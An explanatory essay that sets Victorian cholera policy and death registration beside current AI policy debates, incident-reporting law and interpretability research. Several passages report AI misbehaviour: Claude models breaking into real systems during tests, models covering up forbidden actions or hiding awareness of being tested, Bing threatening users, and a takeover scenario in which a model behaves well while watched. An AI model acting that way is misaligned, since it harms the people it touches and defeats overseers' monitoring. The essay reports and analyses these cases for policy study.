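The table shows no harm under either theory from sewers with a distant outfall or from filtered water. Parliament could therefore act on London's water before most doctors accepted Snow's theory, because members could object to sewage in their drinking water whatever they thought caused cholera. An Act of 1852 required the companies to filter river water for household use and gave them until 1855 to stop drawing it from the tidal Thames.

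The rival theories differed most sharply over quarantine. The General Board of Health, whose leaders believed in miasma, proposed in 1849 that Britain should replace it with sanitary works. The value of disinfection depended on where people used it. Chloride of lime on a street removed the smell but did little against cholera, while in a patient's bedpan it killed the bacteria before they reached a drain.

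### A rule for acting under uncertainty

Suppose an official thinks miasma theory has a probability p of being right, and gives the waterborne theory the remaining 1 − p. The expected value of a measure is then:

expected value = p × (value if miasma theory is right) + (1 − p) × (value if waterborne theory is right)

If both values are positive, the total is positive for every p from 0 to 1, so the official can go ahead without deciding which theory is right. If one value is negative, the decision depends on p.

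The numbers in this example are invented. They represent lives saved each year in an imaginary town, minus the lives the same money could have saved elsewhere.

| Measure | If miasma theory is right | If waterborne theory is right | Expected value at p = 0.8 | Expected value at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewers with a distant outfall | +100 | +60 | +92 | +80 |
| Filtered water | +10 | +150 | +38 | +80 |
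| Street cleaning | +40 | +10 | +34 | +25 |
| Flushing into the river | +80 | −300 | +4 | −110 |

Flushing breaks even when 80p = 300(1 − p), which gives p = 300/380, or about 79 per cent. An official who was 75 per cent sure of miasma theory should have refused to flush, even though he thought it would probably help, because the possible harm was almost four times the possible benefit.

The rule does not determine which measure the town should take first. If the town could afford only one of filtration and street cleaning, the official would have to judge whether p is above about 82 per cent, the point at which street cleaning becomes the better choice. The rule also covers only the theories that someone has thought to include. William Alison, who blamed poverty, would have put a high value on better relief for the poor, which is not in the table. A detail of design can also turn a benefit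 into a harm. The best and worst measures in this example both wash filth out of the town, but they differ in where the pipe ends.

### Flushing London's filth into the Thames

In his 1842 report, Chadwick admitted that sewers would pollute the river, but he judged this an evil "of almost inappreciable magnitude" compared with leaving the filth among people's houses. He weighed harms against benefits, as the rule requires, but he counted both almost entirely as a believer in miasma would, which amounts to setting p at 1.

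Chadwick soon had the power to act on this judgement in London. In November 1847 the government appointed the same 23 commissioners to each of the city's separate sewer districts, and an Act of September 1848 merged the districts into one Metropolitan Commission of Sewers, according to AIM25, a catalogue of London archives. He had chosen most of the commissioners.

Cholera was approaching, and the Metropolitan Commission of Sewers wanted the filth out of the sewers and cesspools quickly. Flushing was much cheaper than sending men down with buckets. Workmen closed a gate across a sewer, let water build up behind it, then opened it so that the rush swept the deposit down to the Thames. The commission printed Thomas Lovick's *Report of Mr Lovick, Assistant Surveyor, on flushing operations* in February 1849 and its *Report on the emptying of cesspools* in March.

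Its own staff had doubts about flushing, but for a different reason. For their *Descriptive Report on the State of the Sewers*, Austin and Smith inspected the Westminster district in early 1849 and found some sewers so decayed that flushing might bring them down. Even under the expensive squares near Hyde Park, they found foul deposits and a disgusting smell. The only part of the district in a fairly satisfactory state was around Seven Dials, a notorious slum. In their summary, they worried about the smell and the brickwork but did not mention the effect on the river.

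The sewage went into the stretch of the Thames that supplied the districts where Farr recorded the highest death rates. Cholera had reached London in the autumn of 1848, and in 1849 it killed about 14,000 people there.

Nobody can say how many of those deaths flushing caused. London's drains had been emptying into the same water for years, and the river would have been dangerous without any flushing. Henry Mayhew's *London Labour and the London Poor* puts the ordinary daily discharge from the more populous districts alone at 9.5 million cubic feet of sewage, roughly 270,000 cubic metres. But the commission added old filth that had been lying underground, and it did so during an epidemic. The policy of abolishing cesspools also continued. The engineer Joseph Bazalgette, who later rebuilt London's drainage, recalled that about 30,000 of them went out of use in some six years, and all the refuse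 went into the river instead.

### The alarm over sewer gas

Sewer gas did far less damage than infected water, but the fear of it lasted for decades and cost a great deal of money. Drains gave believers in miasma a new worry, because they connected houses to the air of the sewers. London property owners who had paid for drains complained to their medical officers that the street gullies now gave off worse gases than anything on their own premises. When the Prince of Wales nearly died of typhoid in 1871, many people blamed the drains of a house where he had stayed.

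Householders fitted water traps and ventilating pipes, and American cities passed plumbing codes and hired inspectors to enforce them. The traps usefully kept out smells and vermin, but they did not protect a family whose drinking water contained sewage. A medical officer who spent the day testing pipes for leaks also had less time to find out where a family's drinking water came from.

Snow had challenged this way of thinking in 1855, when he told a parliamentary committee that fumes from bone-boiling and similar trades did not spread epidemics. *The Lancet* replied that he had fallen down a gully-hole and never got out. In 1887, the chemist Thomas Carnelley and the physiologist John Scott Haldane sampled the air in sewers, including those under the Houses of Parliament, and found fewer microbes in it than in the air outside. Even so, plumbing inspection remained a large part of American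 public health work into the twentieth century.

### Chapin's attack on general cleanliness

American health departments were spending much of their time on rubbish, plumbing and complaints about smells. Charles Chapin, superintendent of health in Providence, Rhode Island, from 1884 to 1932, thought most of this work was useless. From 1902, and at length in his book *The Sources and Modes of Infection* (1910), he argued that germ theory had removed the reason for it.

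Chapin argued that most disease-causing germs do not multiply in dirt and that many die soon after leaving the body. People catch them mainly from other people, through fingers, saliva and shared cups. Many people who spread them are only mildly ill or have no symptoms, so nobody thinks of isolating them. Clean streets do not stop this spread. Chapin claimed that a city's death rate would not measurably change if the city stopped cleaning its streets, collecting garbage promptly and enforcing its plumbing law.

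Chapin tested part of the argument on disinfection. Health departments routinely fumigated a patient's room at the end of an illness. Providence stopped fumigating after diphtheria cases in 1905 and did the same for scarlet fever in 1908, and Chapin found no rise in further cases in the same homes. This was a before-and-after comparison in one city, so it could have missed a small effect, but it was still good evidence against a practice that officials had thought essential.

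Chapin made an exception for excrement, because typhoid and cholera germs leave the body in it. He therefore supported safe water, sewers and the replacement of open privies. He also supported vaccination, clean milk and the isolation of known cases, although he thought isolation achieved less than people hoped because it missed healthy carriers. In his view, street cleaning, garbage collection, plumbing inspection and routine fumigation no longer deserved money from the health budget, though he had no objection to a city cleaning its streets to please its residents.

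Chapin was so determined to discredit miasma theory that he went too far and dismissed the air as an important route for almost every disease. Tuberculosis and measles do spread through the air, and his influence helped to make doctors slow to accept this. In March 2020 the World Health Organization was still telling the public that Covid-19 was not airborne. Believers in miasma had wanted fresh air in crowded rooms for the wrong reason, but ventilation would have protected people against airborne infection, a danger Chapin underrated.

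### Two views of advanced AI

AI researchers disagree in a similar way. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue for one side in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, with very large effects that arrive over decades while people stay in control. A new method may appear suddenly, but firms then need time to build products with it and change how they work. Factories took nearly forty years to gain much from electric power because owners first had to redesign the whole building around it.

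Narayanan and Kapoor think AI adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They cite the company Epic's hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in internal testing but missed two thirds of cases in use. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

The opposing view is that advanced systems may seize control from people. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system with a badly specified goal might try to gain it, and a capable one might behave well under observation until it was strong enough not to need to. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, meaning that it may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, before further measurements settled the question. They accept that models already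 show some deception, but treat it as an engineering problem.

More data has not yet ended the argument. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes experts who look at the same partial evidence on hacking, biological attacks and loss of control but place societal-scale harm anywhere from a few months to decades away.

Events in the summer of 2026 fit both the view that AI is a normal technology and the fear that it could take over. Anthropic's Claude models got into real computer systems during three security tests. Testers had deliberately switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking, but a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the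 models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. People on either side would want a properly sealed test environment.

### What both views support, and what divides them

Narayanan and Kapoor list policies they call "no regret" because they expect these policies to help whatever AI turns out to be. The first four rows of this table come from that list, and the last two are measures on which they expect the two sides to disagree.

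| Practice | If AI is a normal technology | If advanced AI may seize control |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of incidents | Benefit: shows which uses do harm | Benefit: may reveal dangerous behaviour early |
| Protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers | Benefit | Benefit |
| Transparency rules for developers | Benefit | Benefit |
| Stronger defences against cyberattacks and other known threats | Benefit against human attackers | Benefit against human attackers and hostile AI systems |
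| Publishing model weights for anyone to use | Benefit: more competition, and more people able to study and defend | Possible catastrophe: nobody can control further copies |
| Licences that limit who may build powerful models | Harm: concentrates power in a few companies | Benefit: fewer developers to watch |

Narayanan and Kapoor reject multiplying outcomes by their probabilities. They think forecasters' estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe, which differ by orders of magnitude, lack the kind of basis that past accidents give a car insurer or a deck of cards gives a poker player. They add that nobody can reliably say how much a policy would cost, or even whether it would raise or lower the risk. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject.

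These objections matter for the last two rows, where someone has to judge p and the size of the possible harm. They do not affect the part of the rule that needs no p. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

For those rows, they advise governments to go ahead cautiously with measures such as open release, while preparing to change course. That is weak advice for the most capable models, because nobody can take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas the London commission could have stopped flushing. But refusing to publish weights has drawbacks too. If most products depend on a few models, one flaw can expose all of them, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

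Safety measures can also move a danger somewhere worse, as flushing did. For example, developers might give a chatbot access to a user's search history so that it can judge whether a request is malicious. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this breaks a basic rule of computer security, which is to give any program only the access it needs, and that it gives attackers more personal data to steal.

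Victorian doctors with opposite theories could agree on sewers and waterworks, which were expensive and changed the physical conditions that spread disease. The comparison is limited because most of the measures that both sides of the AI dispute accept are reports, legal protections and research. Only the measure in the fourth row of the table reduces harm directly.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

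The disagreement over how much proof a law needs became prominent in California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. He said policy had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill said there was little evidence that models could cause mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems.

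Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding a high standard of proof can prevent people from collecting that proof. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. And a good record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during its tenth launch.

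Casper and colleagues also see a familiar tactic in the demand for evidence before acting on AI. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy used similar words in 1990. These cases show that an industry can misuse the demand for evidence, but people who make it about AI may still be right.

Their proposal separates substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information and usually cost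 little.

They list 15 such rules, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports, and documents describing security and shutdown procedures. Courts could compare one developer's documents with another's. Without a legal duty, companies have a reason to keep quiet, because lawyers often warn them that written records of known dangers may be used against them. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place. Britain, Canada and the United States each had one, a government institute for AI safety.

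One objection is that this would burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading companies had already promised to take many of these steps. Another is that disclosure would lead to stricter laws. They reply that it would do so only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

The California report, which Newsom had commissioned around the time of the veto, was published in June 2025 and moved towards a similar position. Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, alongside harms that have already happened. They argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They recommend transparency, outside evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harms. This is a notable change for Rishi Bommasani,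 a lead writer of the report, who had also led a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise as too vague and too ready to demand strong evidence before committing to any policy.

The draft of the California report drew more than 60 responses. Some critics thought its comparisons with tobacco and oil companies were unfair, because AI companies publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. Others said it drew mostly on policies that had worked and neglected those that had failed. Critics also pointed out that outside evaluators lacked common standards and often could not get access to the models. Several wanted to know exactly what would count as an adverse event. This last concern is the most serious, because mandatory reporting produces little useful evidence if every company defines harm differently.

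British experience supports Casper and colleagues on process rules. Registering deaths did no harm under any theory of disease, and the registers later helped to show the harm done by dirty water. Flushing, a substantive measure, shows what can go wrong when officials act quickly on a mistaken theory. But sewers with a safe outfall were also substantive, and towns that waited for agreement on germ theory before building them would have waited until the 1880s. A better guide to whether a measure should wait is whether it helps under each serious theory, not whether it regulates process or substance.

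### Interpretability without a full explanation

Snow used a silver nitrate test to identify which company supplied a house with water, though the test explained nothing about cholera. Researchers in interpretability, who try to work out what the numbers inside an AI model are doing, have begun to put more effort into tools of that kind. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of a model, by splitting it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

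The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards practical problems on which they could measure progress (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

One example is a tool that Anthropic introduced in May 2026. While a model works, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe these activations in ordinary English and another to turn the description back into activations. The pair scores well when the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so the description has to carry information about them. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used the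 tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

This training does not directly reward a description for being true, so a fluent one may still mislead readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

Both views of AI give reasons to build such tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count the ability to look inside a system as one of the defender's advantages against deception, and anyone who fears a takeover wants to detect hidden intentions. Lindsey's reasons for the change are practical. Investigators already need to know why models broke into real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. It is easier to read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but this method is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing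 its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

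## Counting deaths and counting AI incidents

A register of deaths, like Snow's silver nitrate test, is useful to people who disagree about what causes disease. England and Wales had no complete register until 1 July 1837. Before then, Anglican clergy recorded burials, but they missed many Nonconformists and seldom noted a cause of death. A doctor could describe a filthy court in Leeds, but he had no reliable way to show that people died at a higher rate there than in Norwich.

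### From the registrar's book to a death rate

The General Register Office divided the country into registration districts. Most of them followed the boundaries of the Poor Law unions, the groups of parishes that ran workhouses. Counting then took four steps:

1. A relative, or someone else in the house, told the local registrar the dead person's name, age, occupation and cause of death.
2. The registrar entered the death in a book and issued a certificate for the funeral. Anyone who buried a body without a certificate, and did not tell the registrar within a week, risked a fine of £10.
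3. Every quarter the registrar sent copies of the entries to London.
4. Clerks in London sorted the deaths by district, age and cause, and divided the totals by the number of people in each district.

The burial rule made it hard for families to keep a death out of the count, because a body was harder to hide than a birth. Registrars also earned a fee for every entry, so they had a reason to look for deaths.

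The division in the fourth step made places comparable by giving deaths per 1,000 people a year. Liverpool always had more deaths than a market town because it had more people. From 1841 the General Register Office also ran the census, so it had both the death counts and the population figures it needed.

Farr joined the office in 1839 and worked to make the causes of death comparable too. Doctors used several names for one disease and one name for several diseases, so Farr drew up a standard list, which he thought mattered as much to his work as weights and measures did to physics. But the recorded cause was often only what a relative had told the registrar, since no law required a doctor to certify it until 1874. Officials also argued about causes. When Farr's first tables attributed 63 deaths in the second half of 1837 to starvation, Chadwick, whose commission supervised poor relief, disputed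 the classification, though he had no need to dispute the total number of deaths.

Reformers still had to choose a measure of mortality. In his 1842 report Chadwick relied on the average age at death, which was 17 for labourers' families in Manchester and 38 for those in rural Rutland. In 1844 the actuary F. G. P. Neison pointed out that this average also depends on the ages of the people living in a place. A town with many young couples has many babies and therefore many infant deaths, so its average age at death is low even if each baby is as likely to survive as babies elsewhere.

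Farr avoided this problem by comparing the deaths at each age with the number of people alive at that age. He used such figures to calculate life expectancies at birth of 45 years in Surrey, 37 in London and 26 in Liverpool. He later found that about a tenth of the registration districts, most of them rural, had death rates of around 17 per 1,000. He treated that as a level other places could reach. By his standard, a town of 10,000 people with 230 deaths a year had 60 deaths too many.

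### The threshold in the 1848 Act

Parliament wrote a death rate into the Public Health Act of 1848. Section 8, as it stands in the Irish Statute Book's *Public Health Act 1848*, gave the General Board of Health two grounds for sending an inspector to a town. One was a petition from at least a tenth of the ratepayers, with a minimum of thirty. The other, which applied even if nobody in the town wanted an inspector, was an average of more than 23 deaths a year per 1,000 people over at least seven years.

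Under the 1848 Act, when a town's death rate was above 23 per 1,000, the General Board "may, if and when they shall think fit", order a public inquiry into its sewers, drains, water supply, burial grounds and boundaries. A local board could be created only after that inquiry, so a town with a rate of 30 might wait for years if the General Board had other priorities. Fee and Brown's *The Public Health Act of 1848* describes the death rate as a trigger for compulsion, because the centre could then create a local board without a petition, but this makes the Act sound stronger than its wording.

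Fee and Brown give 23 per 1,000 as the national crude death rate, meaning all deaths divided by the whole population, without adjusting for age. The rate could not be used to distinguish safe drains from dangerous ones, but it gave the General Board a simple argument that people in the town were dying at a higher rate than people in the country as a whole.

The threshold was based on deaths from every cause. An inspector could start work without showing that bad air or bad water had killed anyone, so the dispute over the cause of cholera could not delay him.

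### Why Parliament asked for seven years

Deaths go up and down by chance, even in a town where nothing has changed. If deaths are independent of each other, the usual size of this variation (the standard deviation) is the square root of the expected number. For a town of 10,000 people exactly at the threshold, the figures are:

| Period | Expected deaths | Chance variation in deaths | Chance variation in the yearly rate per 1,000 |
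|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 230 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Seven years | 1,610 | 40 | 0.6 |

A town with an underlying rate of 22, just below the threshold, has roughly a one in four chance of recording more than 23 in any single year, but only about a 4 per cent chance over seven years. The longer period also makes it less likely that a town above the threshold will be missed. If the underlying rate is 25, the chance of recording 23 or less is about one in nine in a single year and less than one in a thousand over seven.

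Even a seven-year average death rate was unreliable for small places. In a parish of 1,000 people, chance moves it by about 1.8 deaths per 1,000, so an ordinary village could cross the threshold by bad luck.

Epidemics violated the assumption that deaths are independent, because one case of cholera leads to others. If cholera killed 100 extra people in one year in a town of 10,000, it added 1.4 deaths per 1,000 to the seven-year average, enough to raise a town's rate from 22 to 23.4. Whether this was a false alarm is debatable, since a town that lost 100 people to cholera probably did need better water.

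The population figure could be a bigger source of error than chance. Censuses came every ten years, and industrial towns grew quickly in between. A town with 10,000 people at the 1841 census might have had 12,500 by 1847. If 250 of them died that year, the true death rate was 20 per 1,000, but dividing by the census figure would give 25. Farr estimated populations between censuses by assuming that growth had continued at its earlier pace, which helped unless a new mill or railway had changed that pace.

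### What the crude rate hid

Two towns can be equally dangerous at every age and still fall on opposite sides of 23. In this invented example, only the mix of ages differs:

| Age group | Deaths per 1,000 in both towns | Share of town A | Share of town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 80 | 15% | 10% |
| 5 to 59 | 10 | 79% | 85% |
| 60 and over | 70 | 6% | 5% |
| Crude death rate | | 24.1 | 20.0 |

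Town B might be a mill town full of migrants in their twenties, an age at which few people die. Its crude rate would then make it look healthier than it was. Applying each town's death rate at each age to the same standard population corrects for this, and gives the two towns in the table identical results. Neison had used this kind of adjustment in 1844, four years before the Act, but Parliament chose the crude rate because it was easier to calculate and a town council could check it.

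Hospitals, workhouses and asylums also distorted local death rates. Registrars recorded a death where it happened, so a villager who died in the county hospital counted toward the death rate of the town where the hospital stood. If 200 residents of a town of 10,000 died in a year, and 35 people from elsewhere died in its institutions, the town's rate rose from 20 to 23.5 per 1,000. The places those people came from looked healthier than they were. The General Register Office began systematically reassigning such deaths to the person's home district in 1911.

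Many registration districts joined a town to the countryside around it, so a dangerous town could go unnoticed. If a district had 10,000 townspeople with a death rate of 26 and 10,000 country people with a rate of 18, its overall rate was 22, below the threshold. Averages for whole towns hid their worst streets in the same way.

These faults mattered less than they might have because a high death rate led to an inspection and did not by itself decide what the town had to build. An inspector could discover that a hospital had inflated the figure. But nobody had to inspect a town whose figure was misleadingly low. Its ratepayers could still petition for an inspection, though they would also have to pay for the sewers.

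### Who has to report AI incidents

A registrar in 1840 rarely had to decide whether someone was dead. The main difficulty for AI regulators is deciding what to count.

California's law has the more precise definition. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

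- Someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm. The law sets the scale at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

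The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Members of the public can also report incidents through the office's confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the office must publish anonymised totals each year, leaving out anything that would endanger trade secrets or security.

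This threshold is high enough that the theft of a leading model's weights would not trigger a report until someone was hurt. The break-ins by Claude models in the summer of 2026 would count only if they had injured someone or involved the kind of deception described in the last item.

The European Union's definition is broader. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*).

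Two groups of companies have a duty to report these incidents, but for now it has practical force for only one, the developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. They must report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", under an article quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This duty has applied since August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

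Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report to national authorities. It formally took effect in August 2026, but the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Until then, Article 73 has little to apply to. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments.

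Companies and officials already disagree about which incidents are serious enough to report. In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident nicknamed "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which added that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that another incident, involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, was reportable but that future ones may not be. By late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

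### Public databases and the missing denominator

The public databases collect a very different set of events. The AI Incident Database gathers news reports and sorts them into seven areas of risk, noting whether a person or an AI system was the main cause and whether the harm was intended. One entry concerns a 17-year-old in Japan whom police suspected of carrying out a cyberattack with AI help. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to write and label its entries. Its entry *RIZAP Employee Uploads Sensitive Customer Data to External AI Service* (2026) classes the upload as an incident, meaning that harm had occurred, although the company soon deleted the data. California would not count an event like that, so adding its count to the databases' would give a meaningless total.

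Tempest-Walters points out that such databases include only events visible enough for a journalist or volunteer to notice. They resemble a list of deaths compiled from newspapers more than they resemble Farr's registers.

AI incident counts also lack a denominator. Suppose a database contains 40 incidents one year and 80 the next. The rate per use doubled if use stayed the same, but fell by 60 per cent if people used AI five times as much. The companies know how many tasks their models perform, but neither SB 53's incident form nor the news reports behind the databases include that number. The right unit is also unclear. Users, conversations and hours of unsupervised work would each give a different rate, and an agent that works alone for a day has more chances to do harm than a chatbot that answers one question.

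### A standard record for every AI recommendation

The scheme that Tempest-Walters proposes would supply a denominator within certain professions, because it records routine uses as well as failures. It reduces each exchange between a professional and an AI system to eight fields. In his example, a bank employee asks whether to approve a mortgage:

| Field | Entry in the mortgage example |
|---|---|
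| Mission | Assess a mortgage application |
| Conclusion | Reject it |
| Justification | The applicant has been in work only a short time |
| Risk level | Medium |
| Policy alignment | Aligned with the bank's lending policy |
| Evidential alignment | Low: short employment predicts default weakly once income is stable |
| Override | Yes: the employee contests the advice |
| Corrective option | Conditional approval |

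A second AI model fills in the record and gives the scores, using the bank's policy and the published evidence as references. With enough records, a bank could find that one kind of advice scores badly far more often than another. Keeping the two alignment scores separate seems worthwhile, because they differed for 51 per cent of the outputs when Tempest-Walters tried the method on a published set of exchanges.

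Human experts would first check the judging model by scoring a sample under the same rules. Their agreement with the model, after allowing for chance, would have to reach 0.61, where 1 is perfect. The model would also score the sample twice to test its consistency, and further tests would check whether it favoured confident, long-winded or familiar-sounding answers. Tempest-Walters compares this to the standardisation of cholesterol tests across more than 500 laboratories, without which researchers could not reliably link cholesterol to heart disease.

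He then proposes a test of whether the short record loses too much information. One statistical model would predict bad scores from the record's fields, and another would predict them from the full conversation. The fields pass if their model's accuracy is at most 0.05 lower, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. He estimates that the test needs about 500 exchanges each from medicine, lending and law.

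Nobody has yet shown that low scores predict harm to patients or borrowers, whereas Farr's clerks counted deaths directly. The scheme also requires written policies, an evidence base and a professional who can overrule the AI, so it would not cover a model that breaks into a computer system on its own.

### What Japan's compulsory count revealed

Japan has something closer to a death register for breaches of personal data. Companies must report each breach to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes the preliminary figures that the commission released for the first time. Reports of unauthorised access stayed below 200 a month from April to June 2026, then rose through the summer. There were 830 in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, some 15 times the daily average for the previous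 financial year.

These figures also lack a denominator, but that hardly matters here because the number of companies in Japan did not grow 15-fold in a year. The increase must have come from more breaches or from better detection and reporting. The short deadline also let officials see the surge within weeks.

The number of reports can exceed the number of attacks because many companies use the same cloud services, so one break-in can produce a report from every customer. On 13 November an attack on a single Japanese provider, Plaid, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). The figures also don't establish that AI was responsible. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are thought to have involved it. As with the 1848 threshold, officials can use the count to decide where to look before anyone has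 settled the cause.

### What a clean record can prove

Counting works well when harm is common. For rare failures, statisticians use a simple rule. If a failure has probability p in each trial, the chance of n independent trials without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the clean record leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Suppose testers give a model 1,000 tasks and it does nothing dangerous. They can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If customers then give it a million similar tasks a day, a rate within that limit could still mean up to about 3,000 dangerous acts a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about three million trials with no dangerous acts.

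Real tests usually provide weaker evidence than this, because a thousand versions of the same task are not a thousand independent trials, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in use.

For a global catastrophe, it is natural to count each year as one trial. The four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 have passed without an AI catastrophe. The approximation is poor for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 53 per cent a year. This does not mean that the risk is anywhere near that high, only that four years without a catastrophe cannot rule it out. Bringing the limit below 1 per cent would take about 300 such years, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout. Developers release more capable models every few months, so even a long record would mostly describe systems that people no longer use.

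Cholera posed the same problem in 1831. A perfect register of British deaths up to 1830 would have contained no cholera epidemic, because there had never been one. It might have given an indirect warning by showing which towns already lost many people to other diseases linked to bad drainage. That warning would have been misleading in some places, because most of Lancashire's manufacturing towns lay outside Farr's cholera fields although their ordinary death rates were very high.

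Near misses could give a similar indirect warning about AI, if they have the same causes as the disaster people fear. Of the four kinds of incident that developers must report to California under SB 53, only a model deceiving its developer can happen before anyone is harmed. The law separately requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models.

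## How boards of health moved from permission to duty, and who inspects AI

A high death rate let the General Board of Health send an inspector to a town, but it did not oblige anyone to build a sewer. Parliament took until 1875 to place that duty on every town and give a central department a workable way to enforce it. Most bodies that now test AI models are still at the earlier stage, because they can examine a model only if its developer agrees.

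### How a town came under the 1848 Act

The General Board began with three members. One was the minister for public works, and the Queen appointed the other two, Chadwick and Lord Shaftesbury, a campaigner for shorter factory hours. Southwood Smith joined them later. UK Parliament's *Extracts from an Act for Promoting Public Health* includes the clause that limited the board to five years, plus the time until the end of Parliament's next session.

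A town came under the Act in five steps:

1. At least a tenth of the ratepayers signed a petition, or the town's death rate passed the threshold.
2. The General Board sent an inspector, usually an engineer. He held a public inquiry, where he questioned witnesses and looked into the town's existing local Acts.
3. He wrote a report, which the General Board published so that people in the town could object.
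4. If the petition came from a place with suitable boundaries and no local Act on these matters, the Privy Council could apply the law by order. Everywhere else the General Board had to draft a provisional order, which had no force until Parliament confirmed it.
5. A local board took charge. In a borough the town council became the local board, and elsewhere the owners and ratepayers elected one.

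Most large towns already had local Acts, so their councils could oppose a provisional order in Parliament. The 1848 Act, as published in the Irish Statute Book, also barred the General Board from altering a profit-making water company's local Act without the company's consent. A town could therefore adopt the whole Act and still depend on a water company that neither it nor the General Board controlled.

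A local board had wide powers over private property. Nobody could build a house without a drain, and if a public sewer lay within 100 feet, the board could make the builder connect to it. Anyone who built a house without a water closet or privy risked a penalty of up to £20, and the board could order the owners of older houses to add one. Builders had to give 14 days' notice before digging foundations, stating the level of the cellar and the position of the privy. The board had to keep the streets swept, and could make owners pave and drain the private street in front of their houses.

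### Which towns adopted it

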